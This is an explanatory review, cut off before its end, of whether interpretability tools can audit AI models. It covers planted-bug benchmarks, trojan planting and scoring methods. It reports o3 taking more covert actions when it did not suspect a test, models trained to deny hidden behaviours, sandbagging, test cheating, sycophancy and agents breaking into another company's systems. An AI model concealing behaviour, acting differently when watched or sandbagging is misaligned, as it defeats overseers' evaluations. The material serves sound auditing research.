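# Can interpretability tools be trusted to audit deployed AI models? Evidence from benchmarks with planted bugs

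## Audits, debugging and the tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability tools produce explanations of why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Engineers use them to trace errors, and auditors would like to use them to find flaws that ordinary testing misses. Researchers test whether the tools are good enough for that mostly by planting a known bug in a model and checking whether a tool helps anyone find it.

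Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a situation in which such a tool would have to work. An engineer has to decide whether a hospital can use a trained image classifier, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image-recognition network), to detect knee arthritis from X-rays. Some of the X-rays carry a hospital tag. In the training data, the tag happened to coincide with the diagnosis, so the network learned to rely on the tag instead of the joint. The engineer doesn't know this. If her test images come from the same source, they contain the tag too, and the accuracy looks fine.

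The engineer is hypothetical, but Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar fault in a real network for detecting hip fractures, which based its decisions on the type of scanner. They call such a feature a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Recognising one takes knowledge of the subject. A radiologist would know that a tag has no bearing on arthritis, but this can't be determined from the pixels alone.

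### What there is to see in a model

These models are neural networks, long calculations that turn an input such as an X-ray or a sentence into an output such as a diagnosis or the next word. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and even an image classifier has many millions of them. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, for each input, so they change from one X-ray to the next while the weights stay the same. Neither the weights nor the activations are labeled, so the engineer could print out every weight of the arthritis model and still not know which ones respond to the tag.

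How much of this an investigator can see depends on her access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a given number in the input or the network changed slightly. Grey-box access covers the levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor might also be able to run any analysis she likes on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights. For most purposes, this is as good as white-box access.

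Casper and colleagues add a further kind, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This access is easy to underrate. An engineer who could look through the arthritis training set, sorted by diagnosis, might notice the tag in a few minutes without any tool.

### Debugging, auditing and who gets to do it

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues define a bug as contamination in learning or prediction that causes the model to make wrong predictions or learn "error-causing associations". The contamination can come from bad training data, damaged weights, or inputs of a kind absent from training. Debugging means finding and fixing the cause of faulty behaviour. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues describe the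 process in steps borrowed from software engineering. The developer gathers context and forms a hypothesis, sets up a way to test it, tests it, and corrects the fault.

Debugging often begins with a symptom, such as wrong predictions that somebody wants to explain. An audit searches a model for flaws or unwanted behaviour that nobody has identified in advance, and it may begin with no symptom. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they include a company's records, security and decision-making in what an auditor should examine. The difference between debugging and auditing matters when judging a tool. One that reliably confirms a suspicion about hospital tags is a decent debugging aid, but it may be no use to an auditor who has never thought of tags.

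Either the developer or an outsider can audit a model, before its release or while people are using it. The developer has full access but also a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can lack that interest, but they usually have much less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed the practice and found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and days rather than weeks to work in. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer gives no access before release, outsiders must test the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide what the model can do and whose rate limits cap the number of queries. Most of the tools described below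 cannot run with such limited access.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want continuous monitoring in addition to periodic deep checks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm that arises while a company is already using the model internally.

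Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access to their models and systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. In March 2026, one METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this as the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with access like that of an employee. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability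 company Goodfire as pilot assessors.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers complained that the assessors' remits were narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Working at a company's offices also doesn't guarantee white-box access, or even black-box access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, as Charnock and colleagues report, could not query the model involved.

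### The families of tool

An interpretability tool produces an explanation, such as a picture, a ranking or a sentence. An explanation can be local, describing how the model treats one input, or global, describing what the model generally uses to recognise a class.

Feature attribution methods, the best-known family, score each part of an input by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. In the arthritis case, the engineer would hope to see a bright patch on the tag and little on the knee. Many of these methods calculate the scores from gradients, while others, such as LIME, fit a much simpler model that imitates the network near one input.

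Concept methods measure how strongly a model's predictions for a class depend on a concept that the user defines by collecting examples, such as X-rays with a tag. TCAV, the concept method that appears most often in the tests, does this by finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept. The result is easier to read than a heat map, but the user has to think of the concept first.

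A third approach, training-example ranking, sorts the examples a model learned from by their influence on its prediction for a given input. If the engineer applied it to one tagged X-ray and the top-ranked examples were other tagged X-rays with quite different knees, she would have a strong hint that the model was relying on the tag. She would need the training set, which outsiders seldom get.

Input synthesis constructs an input that produces a chosen response from the model. For images, the method starts from noise and uses gradients to change the pixels step by step until a particular output, or a unit inside the network, responds strongly. An investigator then checks the resulting image for anything that should not be there. Text is harder because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts, so searches over prompts need workarounds, and the prompts they find often look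 like gibberish.

Much of the newer work on language models examines the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect from the activations whether some information is present, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits the activations into many separate features, which researchers can then label. Researchers also steer models by changing the activations while the model is running, then observe the effect on its answers. Nearly all of these methods require white-box access or something close to it.

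### Three questions to keep apart

Saying that an interpretability tool "works" can mean three things: that its explanation is true of the model, that it helps a person or an AI agent find the flaw, or that it helps more than a method that needs fewer resources. A tool that meets one of these standards may not meet the others, and a fair amount of disagreement about the tools comes from people using different standards.

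A false explanation of a model's behavior can look entirely reasonable. Casper and colleagues note that the reasons language models give for their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced the answer. In 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps could suggest that a model relied on a spurious signal when it did not. In an audit, such a false alarm wastes time and may lead the auditor to reject a sound model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box testing has an advantage here, because an output that an auditor has observed is, by construction, something the system does. She can still draw the wrong conclusion from a set of outputs, but she doesn't have to wonder whether the outputs are faithful. She does have to wonder whether an explanation is faithful, and an ordinary model gives her no known answer to check it against,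 which is what planting a bug provides.

People can misjudge a model even when the explanation they see is accurate. In the 2020 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps put weight on a planted background, but participants who saw heat maps for a model with this kind of bug did not firmly reject it, and some still recommended it for sale. Conversely, a rather inaccurate heat map might draw an engineer's eye to the relevant corner of an X-ray, and she might then work out the rest herself. Evaluations therefore have to test the tool and its reader together. Balayn and colleagues did this with 18 machine-learning practitioners, who looked for bugs in an image classifier through an interface that offered several kinds of explanation. Two-thirds succeeded, but some of the others misread what they saw and chose the wrong bug because the explanation seemed to confirm what they already believed.

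The reader of an explanation may be an AI agent rather than a person. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Charnock and colleagues describe those agents as often unreliable. An explanation that suits a radiologist may not suit an AI agent, and vice versa.

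All 18 of Balayn's practitioners had the interface, so the study has no baseline, meaning a result obtained without the tool under test. Two-thirds of them succeeded, but we don't know how many would have found the bugs with only the images and the model's predictions. In the arthritis case, the baseline might be quite strong. The engineer could try the classifier on X-rays from a second hospital and see whether the accuracy falls. She wouldn't need access to the weights or any reason to suspect the tag in particular.

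Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well other resources can substitute for access to a model's internals. They trained small networks as auditors and varied how many layers of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Internal access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In distinguishing lies from honest replies in four large language models, the layer of activations nearest the output mattered most, and deeper access added little.

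These simulated auditors learned from examples that a real auditor lacks, labelled with the flaw they were looking for. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tested them on kinds of lie that were absent from the training examples, which is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. On these lies, access to more layers did not always improve detection, but a larger auditing network still helped.

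## Arguments for and against using explanations in an audit

Good test results could mislead the engineer in the arthritis example, and Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing in general can mislead in a similar way. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she will miss failures that occur only on inputs she didn't think to try. These failures include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and trojans (also called backdoors), where somebody has trained the model to give a wrong output whenever a particular trigger appears in the input. However many queries she runs without finding a failure, she can't prove that none exists unless she makes further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

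People who want explanations in audits hope that a tool can reveal a fault from how the model works, even when the test scores look fine. Two early studies of ordinary classifiers made this hope seem reasonable.

### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives evidence that explanations can help people notice a flawed classifier. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible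 cue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The effect is large, but every student saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may come from looking at the same ten pictures twice. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow without any tool.

The paper also used a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian scored 94.0% on test posts, with the help of giveaways such as headers and authors' names. A second version, trained without many of these giveaways, scored 88.6%. But on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning mostly picked the better one after reading explanations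 of a few predictions from each.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for faults of this kind in a deep neural network and an older type of image classifier, using a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Both classifiers recognised horses accurately. The network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider, but the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that a picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from car to horse.

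The network had a fault of its own. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that fills out a picture to a square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after software had grouped the heat maps by similarity. This is the more encouraging of the two discoveries for an auditor because nobody had suspected the padding, although a person reading heat maps one at a time had not been enough to find it.

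### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. This is the main argument of Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Several recent models have written in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Apollo and OpenAI checked whether this affects behaviour by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed the remarks about testing, the model's rate of covert actions, in which it hides something relevant from the people it works for, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box test would therefore have made o3 look better behaved than it is when it doesn't suspect a test.

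Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, and Anthropic's readings of activations suggest that models sometimes notice a test without mentioning it. Asking the model is not much better, because models often misstate their own reasons and an auditor looking for deceit can hardly rely on the answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would like a tool that works like an MRI scan, and he set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

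### What the inside of a model might add

Casper and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model changes its answers depending on whether the user is conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can compare answers to many prompts, and if she finds no difference, she has learned something about those prompts. She can also train a probe to predict the user's politics if she has white-box access. If no probe could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on, and she could be more confident about prompts she never tried.

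A model must represent a user's politics to tailor its answers to them, but representing them doesn't mean that it tailors its answers. A user's politics are often obvious from the conversation, so a model may well represent them and still give everyone the same answer. The failure of one probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

Apollo Research adds that safety training can stop a model from expressing an unwanted goal without removing the goal's representation inside it, and that activations are harder to clean up through training than outputs are. Even if that is right, that representation may be hard to detect. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors of Goyal and colleagues scored 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

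Much of what auditors want from white-box access has little to do with explanations. Apollo's minimum for outside evaluators includes the model's raw written reasoning (which Brundage and colleagues would class as grey-box access), versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show. If a developer steers its model in internal tests so that the model treats the test as real use, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Casper and colleagues also emphasize attacks that use gradients to search for inputs on which the model fails. Someone could think auditors need all of this and still doubt that interpretability tools would help them much.

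Charnock and colleagues think that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risk, because someone who can see activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's servers or at its offices. Casper and colleagues point out that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules.

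*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It lists as an advantage of black-box tests that they work on any model, whatever its internal structure. Trojans are perhaps the clearest case for more access, since an auditor is very unlikely to type the trigger by chance. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with trojans and secret loyalties in advanced models, recommends running both black-box and white-box tests on every version a developer saves during training, and checking the training data as well. It concedes that thorough audits of models this large are expensive.

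### Objections to relying on explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% to ignore. A model that reproduces another's outputs may also use different features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS's scores, found that their model used race, and accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history.

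This is a serious problem for imitation-based methods such as LIME, but an auditor doesn't need a complete account of a model. The statement "This classifier relies on the source tag" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues established that it was true by cutting and pasting tags.

They could do so because the tag was easy to recognise and remove. Users often have no such check. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) attributes this to humans having no access to the model's logic. Rudin notes that an engineer who explains one model with another now has two models to troubleshoot. She also shows a picture of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model does with them. Whoever controls a model can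 also manipulate the explanations that others obtain of it.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives an example of how a heat map can mislead and how a user might catch the mistake. The model was 86.6% accurate at detecting tennis rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% accurate in pictures without people. For one photograph, the heat map made the player seem irrelevant to the model's prediction. But when the researchers removed the player, the model no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still predicted one. Hiding the people changed the prediction in 63% of the pictures that had both people and rackets.

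Users can sometimes test what an explanation suggests, but this is an awkward argument for advocates of the tools, because the test needed only edited pictures and the model's predictions. Plumb and colleagues ran it on every pair of object types in their data without using heat maps. Their method does require someone to have outlined the objects beforehand, and if users had overlooked the source tags, the collection would not have included outlines of them.

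The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the general form of this objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as ensuring that a system does not discriminate, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. Knowing what happens inside a network may not even help. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, Krishnan compares this to a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The blog post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further and argues that, for anything people want to do with interpretability, another method would probably work better.

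Krishnan's argument works best when the auditor knows what to look for. For example, an auditor who knows which groups to compare can measure discrimination from a model's outputs. The argument is weaker for a flaw that nobody has identified, or for a model that behaves differently when tested. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. Some researchers have measured how interpretability tools compare with simply questioning the model.

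Interpretability tools also have a limited record of finding previously unknown bugs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, found "comparatively few cases" in which they had done so, and attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on a dataset. A heat map is drawn over a picture, so it can reveal the effect of a tag only if the user has a picture with the tag in it. A user who has that picture might do as well by looking directly at the data and the model's predictions.

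Two years later, Potts (2025), himself an interpretability researcher, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example is the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without help from an analysis of its internals. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to stop working as the stakes rise and the setting becomes more adversarial.

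The aeroplane padding is at least one counterexample from before 2023, and developers have since begun to use activation readings in pre-release audits. The number of discoveries also depends on how many people have looked, and until recently few auditors had the access needed to look.

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand. Three if-then rules based on age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data.

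Where such a model exists, her advice seems right, and an auditor could reasonably ask a court why it uses anything else. However, her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior arrests. She thinks image recognition models can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but she doesn't offer a readable substitute for a large language model. An auditor whose client has already deployed a large language model has to examine that model.

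### Why the argument needs known flaws

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agrees with much of both cases. He expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to become highly reliable for judging the safety of superintelligent systems, and he recommends using both. One weakness of interpretability he lists is the lack of a ground truth to compare its results with.

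An auditor of a deployed model has no complete list of its flaws to check her tool against. If the tool points to a suspicious tag in a picture, she can paste the tag onto other pictures to test whether it affects the model's output. If the tool finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model is sound or the tool missed a flaw. Auditors can therefore count the flaws they confirm but not the ones a tool misses, so nobody can work out what share it catches. The same gap weakens the sceptics' evidence, since a short list of discoveries could result from poor tools, few attempts, or models with few flaws of the kind the tools detect.

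The wolf experiment did not have this problem. The researchers had chosen the 20 photographs, so they knew that the right answer was snow and could count how many students gave it with and without the explanations. In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image classifier for the same reason. They caution that finding a planted trojan is one piece of evidence about a tool's usefulness, not a sufficient measure of it. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now also prefers work that it can check on tasks with an objective measure of success.

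## How a benchmark with planted bugs is built and scored

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that researchers largely evaluated explanations by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted to judge an explanation by how well it serves its purpose, such as helping people identify more errors. Ideally, experts would use the explanations in real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Simplified tasks with lay people would be a cheaper substitute. They thought tests without people were most suitable once experiments with people had shown which measurements to trust.

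Planting a bug gives a test of an interpretability tool a known answer. Adebayo and colleagues did this for heat maps in 2020. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version for language models, which Casper and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper. In his auditing game, an attacker modifies a model so that it violates a written specification, and an auditor describes what is wrong with it. The auditor can inspect the model's internals but has not seen the original model or the attacker's data. A judge who knows about the change then scores the description. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains the model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that it talks about politics too often. The judge gives this description a medium-low score. Hubinger preferred to let the auditor question the model as well, so that the tools would have to be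 more useful than ordinary testing. Anthropic (2025) ran a game of this kind, in which teams of researchers investigated a language model without knowing its hidden objective.

### Choosing and planting the bug

A benchmark designer starts by choosing a bug to plant. Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by source, and in 2020 they tested at least one from each source.

| Source of the bug | Example | How they planted it |
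|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird in the training pictures is in front of a blue sky, so the network treats sky as a sign of a bird | Placed all birds on skies and all dogs in a bamboo forest |
| Model parameters | Faulty code resets trained weights to their starting values | Reset a trained network's weights one layer at a time, from the output end |
| Test-time input | The network receives a kind of input that was absent from its training data | Gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits |

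Testing a tool on one kind of bug doesn't show how well it would find the others. A heat map might show that a model relies on the sky and still be useless for finding mislabelled training pictures. The scheme also suits classifiers better than language models. When a language model flatters its users, there is no wrong label to trace, although someone may well have introduced the flattery through the training data.

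Trojans usually enter through the training data too. For trojans triggered by a small patch, Casper and colleagues pasted the patch onto 1 in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. For others, they changed only the labels, for example by labeling pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Careless planting can produce a different bug from the intended one. They blurred the edges of the patches because the network might otherwise have learned to react to sharp edges. To make a strawberry cause the network to classify a red wolf as a goose without affecting other pictures, they also pasted strawberries onto pictures of other things and left those labels unchanged.

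A designer can also set a network's weights by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AttributionLab* with a 17-layer network that counts the pixels of each colour, so they know exactly which pixels matter. Nobody builds working classifiers this way, and they use the network only as a sanity check. A tool that fails on it is suspect, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network.

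Researchers usually plant flaws in language models by fine-tuning them, and call the resulting models "model organisms". For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it. The models trained on documents were still easier to audit, so a benchmark containing only those models would have made the tools look better than they are.

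### Proving that the model relies on it

A network may not use a planted signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with objects that revealed the label both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed it used both would have penalised a correct explanation for leaving out the centre.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested their bird-and-dog network on images of skies and bamboo forests with no animals, and it classified 97% of them as expected. This shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network uses nothing else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A heat map that highlights the dog may therefore be right, even though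 the answer key lists only the background.

For their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score. They planted each signal in one class, which they call the aligned class. The score is the probability that adding the signal to an input moves the model's prediction into that class, counting only inputs that the model had put in some other class:

spurious score = P(prediction with the signal is the aligned class | prediction without it is another class)

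One of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used was to estimate the age group of a hand from an X-ray, with a test set of 200 images and a hospital tag planted in the pre-puberty class. Suppose a model assigns 40 of the 200 untagged X-rays to pre-puberty. The researcher sets those aside, pastes the tag onto the other 160 and runs the model again. If the model now assigns 144 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. If it assigns 8, the score is 0.05. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the planted signals. They call it normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals they used and for every class, which makes 15 scores in this task.

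If the 40 X-rays were not set aside, a model that ignores the tag completely would score 0.20 instead of 0, because it would still assign 40 of the 200 tagged X-rays to pre-puberty. The two thresholds also exclude models with intermediate scores, such as 0.5. The experiments therefore compare strong reliance on the tag with almost none, and can't show how well a tool works when reliance is partial, which may be common in practice.

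Zhou and colleagues reassign the labels at random before adding the signal, which lets them guarantee that a model relies on the signal instead of measuring its reliance afterwards. If they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a model's expected accuracy can't exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, unless it uses the signal. With r at 0.5, the original picture doesn't help predict the label, so a model that gets 95% of new pictures right must be relying on the added signal, such as a watermark. They also warn that the answer key may need to include places where a signal is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top, so a heat map that highlights the empty top edge is correct.

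Trojans also vary in strength. Casper and colleagues' patch trojans worked on 92% to 98% of test images, but those triggered by everyday objects such as forks worked on only 31% to 43%. If people using a tool fail to identify the fork trigger, the tool may be poor, or the model may have learned the trojan only weakly.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend measuring how often a language model shows the planted behaviour with the trigger and how often without it. They trained one model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. If it gave that diagnosis just as often for men, its fault would differ from the one in the answer key. They also recommend checking that the training has not damaged the model in other ways. By their count, all 11 earlier projects they reviewed reported how often the planted behaviour appeared,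 but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

### Training a clean model and running the tool

A tool that flags every model as relying on a hospital tag will catch every model with that planted bug, so the benchmark also needs clean models to reveal false alarms. Each clean model must match the flawed one in everything except the bug. Otherwise, the tool's explanations of the two models might differ for some unrelated reason.

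Using such pairs, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared the flawed model's heat map for a tagged X-ray with the tag's position, to see whether the tool finds a signal that is visible in the image. They also compared the two models' heat maps for *untagged* X-rays. If those maps look alike, an engineer who has only untagged X-rays gets no warning of the flaw. A third comparison was between the two models' maps for tagged X-rays, where a close resemblance means that the tool raises a false alarm about the clean model. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) bases its whole test on whether a tool's pictures of an abnormal model differ from those of normal ones.

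Testing a method on clean models, which have no planted bug, can change the conclusion about how well it works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. Training such a model on a single correct demonstration reliably restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone does not show that a model was sandbagging. *AuditBench* has no clean models among its 56, and the investigator knows that there is something to find.

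A benchmark's design includes how much the investigator knows about the planted bugs. In the 2022 user study, Adebayo and colleagues told one group of participants about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Telling everyone would have tested whether the tools can confirm a suspicion, which is closer to debugging than to auditing. Prior knowledge also causes a problem when researchers adjust a tool until it finds bugs they planted themselves, because its score on those bugs will be too high. Casper and colleagues planted four more trojans, kept them secret, and invited others to look for them.

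### Four ways to score the result

If the bug has a location, such as the corner of an X-ray, the designer can measure how well the explanation overlaps with it. Zhou and colleagues calculate the share of a heat map's total weight that falls inside the known region. This share has to be compared with the region's size, because a random map puts about 40% of its weight in a region that covers 40% of the picture. For explanations that select pixels, Zhou and colleagues use recall (how much of the region the explanation selects) and precision (how much of the selection lies in the region). If the region has 100 pixels and the explanation selects 200, of which 80 are in the region, recall is 80% and precision is 40%. Recall isn't enough on its own, because an explanation that selects the whole picture has 100% recall.

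Overlap is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether anyone looking at the map would notice the tag or see why it matters. Designers also can't use it for bugs that have no location, such as some of Casper and colleagues' trojans, which respond to the style of an entire image (a wood-grain texture, for example).

People can judge the explanations instead. Casper and colleagues showed each tool's pictures to 100 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. This doesn't test whether people could discover the trigger unprompted, which is harder than recognising a fork on a list. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. That is closer to an auditor's decision, but a participant can reject a bad model for the wrong reason, so the researchers also asked for reasons.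 In 2020, most of those who rejected a model with mislabelled training data did so because of its wrong predictions, not the heat maps.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submits ten guesses. A language model decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool, more than 11,000 in total. Human teams could hardly run that many, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer.

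The success rate depends on both the quality of the tool and the skill of the agent, so a low score doesn't show the designer which of the two to improve. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good lead, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Wrong guesses also aren't penalized as long as one of the ten is right, whereas an auditor who reported nine false flaws along with a real one would soon lose her client's trust. An agent may also find a real problem and get no credit for it, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the original model already had.

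The remaining method tests whether the investigator can predict the model's behavior on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested this as a test for people. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about one to four of the ten facts in each input, and kept only the models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. A rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of one tool, and writes down its guess at the rule. A second language model applies that guess to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the trained model's answers that it predicts correctly.

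Scoring predictions of the model's answers requires no judge to interpret a description, but an investigator can predict well without finding the right rule. Zhong and colleagues therefore also score whether the agent named the right facts. Rare flaws are a bigger problem for prediction scores. If a trigger appears in one input in a thousand, an investigator who misses it can still predict 99.9% of the answers.

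### Comparing the score with a baseline

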